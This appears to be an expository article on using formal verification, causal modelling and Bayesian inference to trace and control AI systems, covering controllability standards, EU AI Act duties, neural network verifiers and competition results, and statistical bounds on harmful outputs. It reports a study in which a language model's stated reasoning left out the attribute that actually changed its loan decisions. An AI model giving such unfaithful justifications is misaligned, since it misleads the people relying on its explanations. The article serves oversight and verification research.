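# Formal verification, causal models and Bayesian inference as means to trace and control AI systems

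## What traceability and controllability mean

Researchers use three families of mathematical methods, formal verification, causal modelling and Bayesian inference, with the aim of making AI systems traceable and controllable. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from records or analysis, which inputs, steps and causes produced an output or action. Controllability is the property of an AI system that allows a human or other external controller to intervene in its functioning. Both are harder to achieve in a learned system, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, than in a hand-written program. A programmer can usually trace a wrong result in a hand-written program to a line of code, but a large learned system has billions of parameters instead of such lines.

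Engineers can use logical verification to determine whether a behaviour can ever happen, and probabilistic verification to determine how often it happens. They can use causal modelling to find out what caused it, and Bayesian inference to work out how sure to be, given the evidence.

### Controllability

The definition of controllability comes from ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification. It defines a system as controllable if it meets two conditions. The system can represent its states to a controller, for instance as internal parameters or observable characteristics, well enough for the controller to control it. It can also accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. ISO/IEC call the state of a system that can no longer receive or execute feasible instructions an "out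 of control state". The possible reasons they list include interrupted communication, limited resources and "system defection".

ISO/IEC define the controller as an authorized human or another external agent, so it need not be a person. They treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control. A shield fits this pattern because it blocks or replaces the AI system's unsafe actions while it runs. Engineers derive the shield from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

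Neither condition requires the controller to know why the system behaves as it does. ISO/IEC write that controllability "can be important" for AI systems whose techniques cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour. For example, a bank clerk can overrule a credit model that nobody at the bank understands. Conversely, even a perfect reconstruction of a decision comes too late to stop it if it is finished a week afterwards. The two goals overlap at the first condition, since a controller has to see something of the system's state in time to act on it. ISO/IEC also count uncertain states as unsafe, so a controller who cannot tell what state the system is in should assume it is unsafe.

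### Three kinds of trace in one refused loan

Definitions of traceability vary. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. The software engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines it, seemingly more modestly, as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" between items such as requirements, system elements and tasks. A bank could meet the second definition and still be unable to tell an applicant why it turned her down. Part of the difficulty is that "trace" can mean a log of what happened, a justification that supports the output, or an account of the computation that caused it.

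An invented example separates them. Suppose a bank's software gives each applicant the score

$$s = 2 - 4d - 0.5p$$

where $d$ is the share of the applicant's income that goes on debt payments, and $p$ is 1 if she lives in a postcode with many past defaults and 0 otherwise. The software approves the loan when $s$ is zero or more. A computer fitted the numbers 2, 4 and 0.5 to past loans. (A neural network is the same kind of object on a far larger scale: a function that passes its input through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps, with parameters that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples.) An applicant with $d = 0.41$ and $p = 1$ scores $2 - 1.64 - 0.5 = -0.14$, and the bank refuses her.

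The log records the time, the application, the software version, the score and the refusal, so the bank can show which version handled the application. But if the software is a large neural network, the bank can't tell from the log what in the application led to the score, or whether the refusal was acceptable.

As a justification, the bank writes to the applicant that her debt ratio of 41% exceeds its guideline of 40%. The figure is correct and the guideline exists, but an employee could write that letter from the application and the rule book alone, without seeing the log or the score. The guideline also did not decide the case. With a ratio of 39% she would have scored −0.06 and still been refused, while with a ratio of 41% and a different postcode she would have scored 0.36 and got the loan.

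The causal account is that the applicant's postcode lowered the software's maximum ratio from 50% to 37.5%, and her ratio fell between the two. An analyst with a copy of the software can work this out without a log, but cannot then tell whether the bank ran that copy on the day. The account explains how the refusal came about but does not justify it, because the bank may well have no right to use the postcode.

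Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, follows earlier work in distinguishing an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. Brandes also tested how much a machine can check about such records, using 164 versions of three invented decision records, each with one planted defect. A standard format check caught every deletion of a required field but none of the other defects, and it accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all blank. A false record passed even the fuller set of checks that Brandes devised. Citing Zhao and colleagues, Brandes adds that a log written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing, however well it is protected against tampering. Brandes also looked at 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act,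 and in 18 of them no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked.

Real AI systems can also give justifications that leave out the cause of a decision. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next fragment. A program uses these probabilities to draw a fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the role of loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications. For each application, another model wrote paired versions that promoted or removed one attribute. The researchers counted the pairs in which the decision flipped and checked whether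 the reasoning cited the attribute.

A sentence about an applicant's religion was enough to change some decisions by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, yet it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the applicant, but as a concern outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved the applicant.

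One flipped pair proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same file on two runs. The evidence is that, over 2,500 pairs, more flips went in one direction than in the other. According to the statistical test, the probability of a surplus this large would be about one in a million if religion had no effect. The 12.4% figure is less certain, because it depends on another language model's judgement of what counts as citing religion. The method identifies a sentence in the input that influenced the decision, but it does not show what happened inside the network between that sentence and the answer.

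The kind of trace limits the kind of control it allows. The bank can use the log to find everyone whom the same software version refused and reopen their cases. The applicant can use the justification to dispute the figure or the guideline, though in this example her dispute would fail. Only the causal account points an engineer to the postcode term, which the engineer can delete if the formula has three parameters. In a network with billions of parameters, an engineer who knows that the postcode matters still does not know which parameters to change, or what else would change with them.

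### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act turns both goals into duties for "high-risk" systems. In the European Commission's text, the record-keeping rules of *Article 12* require such systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, to ensure "a level of traceability" appropriate to their purpose. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. The human oversight rules of *Article 14* require that the people in charge of oversight be able to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These oversight requirements are close to ISO/IEC's pair of conditions, and ISO/IEC describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

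So the Act requires a log and a means of intervention, but neither article requires an account of the computation. The closest duty is to enable correct interpretation of the output, taking into account the available interpretation tools. As Brandes notes, Article 86 also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could perhaps meet this requirement with a letter like the one above. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures there come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

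These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. Credit assessment is an Annex III use, as the National Law Review notes, so a lender has until December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

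### The basic tools

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. For example, a specification might be "the software never refuses an applicant whose debt ratio is 30% or less". The score falls as $d$ rises and as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so the worst case is $d = 0.30$ with $p = 1$, which gives $2 - 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.3$, an approval. This calculation proves that the specification holds for every possible applicant. The software does not meet a different specification, "two applications that differ only in postcode get the same decision". The refused applicant is a counterexample, which is a concrete input on which the specification fails.

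For larger systems, a program called a checker does this work. A checker is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. A program that tried a million random applications and then reported the property as proved would be unsound, because the next application might fail. A checker can be sound without being complete. Suppose it replaces the term $4d$ with a loose upper limit of 2 to save computation. Its worst case for the 30% specification becomes $2 - 2 - 0.5 = -0.5$, so it cannot confirm the property and returns "unknown", even though the property is true.

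In *Trustworthy AI*, a lecture on these methods, Wing (2025) writes the classical task as $E, M \models P$, meaning that the program $M$ satisfies the property $P$ in environment $E$. For machine learning, she replaces $E$ with $D$, a model of the data that the system will meet, and notes that $M$ is now machine-generated and no human can read it. $P$ may also involve probabilities, such as how often something happens rather than whether it can happen, and these depend on the population as well as the software. If 12% of the bank's applicants have debt ratios above 37.5% and up to 50%, then switching the postcode would change the decision for that 12%. A recession could double that share without any change to the formula. Nobody can observe future applicants, so, as Wing points out, any $D$ rests on assumptions about unseen data. These assumptions belong in a safety case, which is a structured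 argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that determine each one from its direct causes. In the bank's case, the address sets $p$, then $d$ and $p$ set the score, and the score sets the decision. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the other equations unchanged. An analyst who sets $p$ to 0 in one file and holds $d$ at 0.41 isolates the effect of the postcode. Comparing approval rates between postcodes would mix that effect with the effect of debt, because people in the other postcodes may also have less debt. The full set of equations for a large network is too big to serve as an explanation, so researchers look for a small causal model that predicts how the network responds to matching interventions. They call this relation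 between the model and the network causal abstraction.

Bayes' rule tells an observer how to revise the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing evidence $E$ (no longer Wing's environment):

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Bayesian inference revises a prior probability in light of evidence, and the revised probability is called the posterior. For example, an auditor cannot see inside a bank's language model, whose answers vary a little from run to run. She gives a probability of 20% to the hypothesis that it penalises certain postcodes. She submits two applications that differ only in postcode, and the model approves one and refuses the other. If she expects such a split half the time when the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the posterior is $0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04)$, about 71%. A colleague who started at 2% would reach only 17% from the same test.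 Both calculations are correct, so the auditors' reliability has to be judged by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an auditor is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which she gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true.

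## Proving that a trained network has a property

The worst case of the bank's formula takes one line of arithmetic to find, because the score only falls as the debt ratio rises. A neural network's output can rise and fall many times as a single input changes, so its worst case is not obvious. A neural network verifier either calculates the worst case or computes a limit that the worst case cannot exceed.

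### Bounds and cases

The user first writes the property as constraints on inputs and outputs. In the notation of *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the claim to prove is

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad \Phi(x) \notin \mathcal{S}$$

where $\Phi$ is the network, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs that the property covers, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of forbidden outputs. A common property is local robustness. In that case $\mathcal{X}$ contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of one given photograph by at most a radius $\epsilon$, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains every output that puts the image in a different class from the photograph. The verifier looks for a violation, which is an input in $\mathcal{X}$ with an output in $\mathcal{S}$. If it can prove that none exists, the property holds.

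Take a tiny invented network whose input $x$ lies between −1 and 1:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

ReLU is a very common non-linear step in neural networks. It returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The property to prove is that $y$ is at most 1.5. (A person will notice that $y$ is just the absolute value of $x$, so its maximum is 1, but a verifier has to get there by bounding.)

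The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. The limit of 2 is sound but above 1.5, so the verifier must return "unknown". The limit is loose because interval arithmetic allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both be 1, which no value of $x$ produces.

So the verifier splits the problem at $x = 0$. When $x$ is zero or more, $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1$ equals $x$, so $y$ is at most 1. When $x$ is zero or less, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ equals $-x$, so $y$ is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the property.

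Each split can double the work, so verifiers try to tighten the bounds first. Linear bound propagation replaces the constant limits with straight lines. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never exceeds $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ never exceeds $(1-x)/2$. These two bounds add up to 1 for every $x$, so the property follows without any split. The lines reflect that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same $x$, while the intervals ignore this.

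Many verifiers store this information as a zonotope, a set defined by a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move away from it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a routine that computes exactly how a linear layer transforms the zonotope. At each non-linear step, the verifier replaces the curve with a line and adds an interval that covers the error. These errors can grow from layer to layer. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), such methods "can make stupid mistakes" when the approximation gets too coarse, but work well in practice.

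Linear bounds are not always enough to prove a true property. Suppose the network computes $k = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, whose maximum is 0.5, and the property is that $k$ is at most 0.6. The verifier needs an upper line for the first term, again $(x+1)/2$, and a lower line for the second, which can be $a(x - 0.5)$ for any slope $a$ from 0 to 1. The best slope, 0.5, gives an upper bound of 0.75, which is too loose to prove the property. If the verifier splits the input range at $x = 0$, both terms are zero in the negative half. In the positive half the first term is exactly $x$, and a slope of 1 gives an upper bound of $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$, which proves the property.

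This alternation is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the whole problem, splits it into cases if the bound is too loose, discards the cases it has proved and continues with the rest. The most successful current verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, is named after two parts of the procedure. Alpha-CROWN adjusts slopes like $a$ to get the tightest bound, and beta-CROWN incorporates each case's conditions, such as $x \geq 0$, into the bounds.

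### Reluplex and the cost of exact answers

Guy Katz and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with Reluplex, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Such a program decides whether any values satisfy a given combination of logical and arithmetic constraints. The user gives Reluplex the network's equations and the violation to search for. It handles the linear equations with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, and delays splitting on each ReLU as long as possible because many never need to be split.

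Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the aircraft's state, and scores five possible advisories. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026, three verifiers each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

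The worst case remains despite this progress. A network with 300 undecided ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ cases, about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a verifier that was always exact and fast would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. A benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester illustrates this connection. He starts from logical formulas made up of conditions such as "A or not B or C", where the problem is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the conditions in a formula.

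Manino turns each formula into a network with one input per variable, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. One output reaches 1 only if every condition in the formula holds. The other is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the specification can exclude such inputs. An input that meets both constraints is therefore a solution of the formula, and proving that no such input exists proves that the formula is contradictory. NP-completeness implies that every known method must fail on some networks, but a particular network may still be solvable. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 100 of Manino's networks, which have up to 100 variables.

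### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The main measure of the field is a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes its rules and results (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). Eleven teams took part, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect result.

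The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. But the total gives a flattering picture of scale, because nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. The results by benchmark are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Proved | Counterexample | Not solved |
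|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence filters) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (binary networks) | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
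| VGG16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property concerns one photograph and allows slight changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Each proof does not cover any other photograph, including one of the same object from another angle.

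The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and 77 of their 200 instances remained open. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, weighs the parts of its input against one another in a step called attention, which is hard to bound. The benchmark's designers had already made verification easier by cutting the transformers down to two and three layers and replacing one of the standard components. These models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property allows each pixel value to change by 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. However, the designers left out the images that a basic verifier could handle, so the share of all images that alpha-beta-CROWN could verify should be higher than 123 in 200.

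The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN easily handled networks with 67 million parameters but only two inputs, because it can split a two-dimensional input set directly. The type of non-linear step, the number of inputs that may vary, how much they may vary and how the developers trained the network all affect the difficulty.

Some developers train networks with verification in mind, using a method called certified training. The training program computes an upper bound on the network's worst error for images close to each training image, then adjusts the parameters to lower both that bound and the ordinary error. This is one of the few ways verification directly gives developers some control over a network, because the calculation that would prove the property is also used to work out which way to adjust the parameters.

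Training methods of this type lower accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used a recent one to train several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Kaulen measured each network's certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which alpha-beta-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds per image, that no allowed change alters the answer. When each pixel value could change by up to 2 out of 255, one network classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. When the limit was 8 out of 255, a network of the same design had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A wider network at the smaller limit had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's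 images, so part of the difference in certified accuracy may be due to the verifier rather than the network.

The cersyve benchmark, from Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon universities, tests a property that is not local. It covers controllers for physical systems. The verifier has to prove, for every state in a bounded region, that the controller respects its safety constraint and that the system never leaves the set of states marked as safe. This is much closer than a local property to what an engineer would want to know before switching such a system on. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 12 instances, six with a proof and six with a counterexample. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the systems have two to six state variables.

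### Attempts on language models

A specification for a language model is harder to write, because small changes to a text don't form a simple region the way small changes to pixels do. The safeNLP benchmark works around this. One of its networks is a filter that should recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. Marco Casadio and colleagues generated rewordings of each such question, used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, and drew the smallest box that contains all the embeddings. The property to prove is that the filter recognises every point in the box as such a question.

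The winning verifier found a counterexample for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, which include some for a second filter on medical questions. Some of these counterexamples may not matter, because a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence. A new rewording could also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof covers a two-layer filter but leaves out the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

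*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to prove a property of a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The property is that the most likely next token (a word or a fragment of a word) remains the most likely of the 50,257 in the vocabulary when the embedding of the text moves by up to a small radius. With a radius of 0.002, the method proved this for 20 of 50 samples. Changing even one word would move the embedding much further, so probably no other text falls within this radius, and the result concerns numerical noise more than rewording.

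A second reason for caution is that the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, which a sound bound would not need. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were unsound. A factor of 2 produced no unsound certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is good statistical evidence but not a proof.

Attention is the main obstacle here too. For each token, attention computes a score for every token it may draw on, and a function called softmax turns the scores $s_j$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

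$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}$$

Suppose two tokens have scores between 0 and 1, softmax turns these scores into weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a verifier must find the smallest possible value of $a_1 + 2a_2$. Either weight can fall to 0.27, so bounding them separately gives a minimum of 0.27 + 0.54 = 0.81. But the weights sum to 1, so when $a_2$ is 0.27, $a_1$ is 0.73, and the true minimum is 1.27. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find this minimum exactly. The method sorts the tokens by their coefficients (1 and 2 here), gives those with the smallest coefficients their highest scores and the rest their lowest, and tries every cut-off point. In the example, the three candidates give 1.5, 1.27 and 1.5. For $K$ tokens there are only $K + 1$ candidates, instead of the $2^K$ combinations of extreme scores.

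This helps a good deal on small models. For an attention network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the certified share of correctly classified images rose from 20.3% to 77.8% when brightness could vary by 3% of the full scale. With all ten digits and the same brightness variation, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that their bound is the tightest possible from the score intervals alone, so any further gain has to come from information the intervals omit, such as how the scores rise and fall together. They tested image classifiers but no language models, so the method is only a possible component of a future verifier for language models.

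*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi et al., 2026) aims to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a text token by token and multiplies numerical weights along the way. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such machines and checking their properties. Access to a model's structure matters because a verifier that can only query the model has to try every input in the worst case, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens.

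In the conversion, Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite a single attention layer as a recurrence that updates a running average with each token. The printed recurrence already yields the correct average, so the division they add at the end seems to be a slip. For example, with two scores of 0 and values of 1 and 3, the recurrence gives the correct average of 2, and the division changes it to 1. The recurrence also needs the last token's query before it reads the first token. They then approximate the recurrence with an automaton, using a table with a row and a column for every text up to some maximum length. For GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum length of two tokens, that table would have more than 2.5 billion rows. The final comparison between a model and an automaton relies on samples, so it gives a statistical guarantee.

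NeuralSAT, another verifier in the competition, comes from a team that has also announced ZonoGPT, a zonotope-style method for large GPT models. None of the results above yet proves anything about what a language model will say in a conversation.

### What a proof leaves behind

When a property fails, the verifier produces a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. This is probably the most useful record that verification leaves. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it on that input and see the failure. A developer can add the input to the training data or add a check that screens inputs before they reach the network. But a counterexample does not show which part of the computation went wrong, and after a fix for that input, the network may still fail on similar ones.

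When a proof succeeds, the verifier typically reports only that the property holds, not why a given input led to a given output. Researchers have therefore used verifiers to produce explanations with a guarantee. One type is a set of input features that, as long as they keep their values, guarantee the same decision whatever values the other features take.

Under the bank's formula $s = 2 - 4d - 0.5p$, an applicant with a debt ratio of 55% scores −0.2 or −0.7 depending on her postcode, and the bank refuses her in both cases. Her debt ratio alone determines the decision, so the bank can truthfully give it as the whole reason. The applicant with a ratio of 41% would have been approved with the other postcode, so her refusal depends on both features. A verified explanation would have included both and shown that the bank's letter, which mentioned only her debt, was incomplete.

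*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that starts from a mistake the user is particularly worried about, such as a car's vision system taking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that mistake, then finds the largest group from the top of the ranking that can change by $\epsilon$ without making the dangerous class win. It uses binary search, so it needs few calls to the verifier. In an example with 16 pixels, it tests the top 16, then 8, 4, 6 and finally 5, and finds that the guarantee holds for the top five but fails when the sixth is added.

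The guarantee assumes that all other pixels stay the same, whereas in the bank's example the other features could vary. It also covers only the chosen mistake, so the network may still confuse the stop sign with some third sign. The ranking is a heuristic, so Wang and colleagues prove that the network withstands changes to these pixels, but not that these pixels matter most. They tested the method on small networks that classify images or steer a taxiing aircraft.

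Both types of explanation rely only on the network's inputs and outputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues examined the internal workings of small transformers they had trained to return the largest number in a short list, and set out to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The obvious proof is to run the model on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes $64^4$ runs, about 17 million, and every extra position multiplies the number of runs by 64.

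Knowing how the model works can shorten the proof. Suppose the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A proof can then check that the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs gets more attention by some margin, and separately that copying works. Checking pairs instead of lists makes the proof much shorter, but the guarantee is usually weaker because the proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

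Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This suggests testing an explanation of a network by how much it shortens the proof and how much accuracy the proof still guarantees. The main difficulty was noise in the network's parameters that no explanation accounts for. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of these small irregularities, and the allowance grows with each step of the network's computation. The models had only one attention layer, so the problem may be worse in large language models, which have dozens.

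### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program and may have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. An early prototype called Agate had 955 such answers, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and the winner had one each. These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out.

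The count also misses errors, because in most benchmarks nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT reported a proof for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN, and received the top score on that benchmark. All 200 proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they say the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. SobolBox only samples inputs and searches for ones that violate the property, and its developer calls its positive results unsound. It still reported 204 properties as proved and received only two penalties in the whole competition.

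One remedy is to test verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. The alpha-beta-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 60 instances in which some of the networks contain counterexamples that the usual attacks fail to find. NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties on it, and alpha-beta-CROWN incurred one, its only penalty in the main track.

Even if a verifier has no bugs, its proof may not hold for the running system, because most proofs assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, while computers round. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can do these operations in different orders and produce slightly different outputs, so they may assign an input close to the boundary between two classes to different classes.

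Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 the organisers have run each counterexample on a fixed reference program and required the input to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference program rounds too. PyRAT, the verifier that came third, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

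A more thorough answer is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For the first toy network, such a proof would consist of two cases:

- If $x \geq 0$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $h_1 = x \leq 1$, so $y \leq 1$.
- If $x \leq 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = -x \leq 1$, so $y \leq 1$.

The checking program has to confirm that the cases cover all inputs and that each inequality follows from the ones before it. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the split, so a bug in the search can stop the verifier from producing a proof but cannot make the checker accept a false one. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition and point to several research groups that already produce them. For a hard instance, the list of cases can become very long, so the proof takes a lot of space to store and a lot of time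 to check.

The need for independent checks may be growing. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances without a penalty. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning produced mostly by instructing a language model. If a verifier wrote out its proofs, users would not have to trust its code or the model that wrote that code. They would still have to check that the proof is for the version of the network in use, because a proof no longer applies once retraining changes the parameters.

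## Bounding the probability of a failure

A verifier's proof covers the numbers that a network computes from an input. In a language model, those numbers are probabilities, which a program uses to draw each token at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Softmax, which produces the probabilities, never returns zero, so every text has a nonzero probability unless the program excludes unlikely tokens. A specification that the model never outputs a certain kind of text is therefore false for almost any model that samples this way, so researchers try to work out how likely such text is.

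Checking only one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will answer harmfully if asked many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The same change raised the share from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

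Some of this increase may come from the judge, a language model that classified the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would get at least one false flag. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must be well below one in 10,000, since only 17.9% of the requests got any flag, but it could be higher for other models.

### What a clean test proves

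Suppose a tester samples $n$ answers to one prompt and finds no harmful ones. If the true probability of harm is $q$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-q)^n$. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, excludes the values of $q$ that would make the observed result too unlikely. For zero failures its upper bound is

$$\bar{p} = 1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error, half of it for each end of the interval. With 1,000 clean answers and 99% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the bound is $1 - 0.005^{1/1000}$, or about 0.53%. If the model really failed that often, only one test in 200 would come out clean. A service that answers the prompt a million times a day could therefore still produce up to about 5,300 harmful answers a day.

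The 99% describes the procedure, which gives an interval containing the true value in at least 99 of 100 such tests. A Bayesian estimate of reliability would give a probability for the value itself, but it needs a prior. The bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 5.3 million answers without a single failure.

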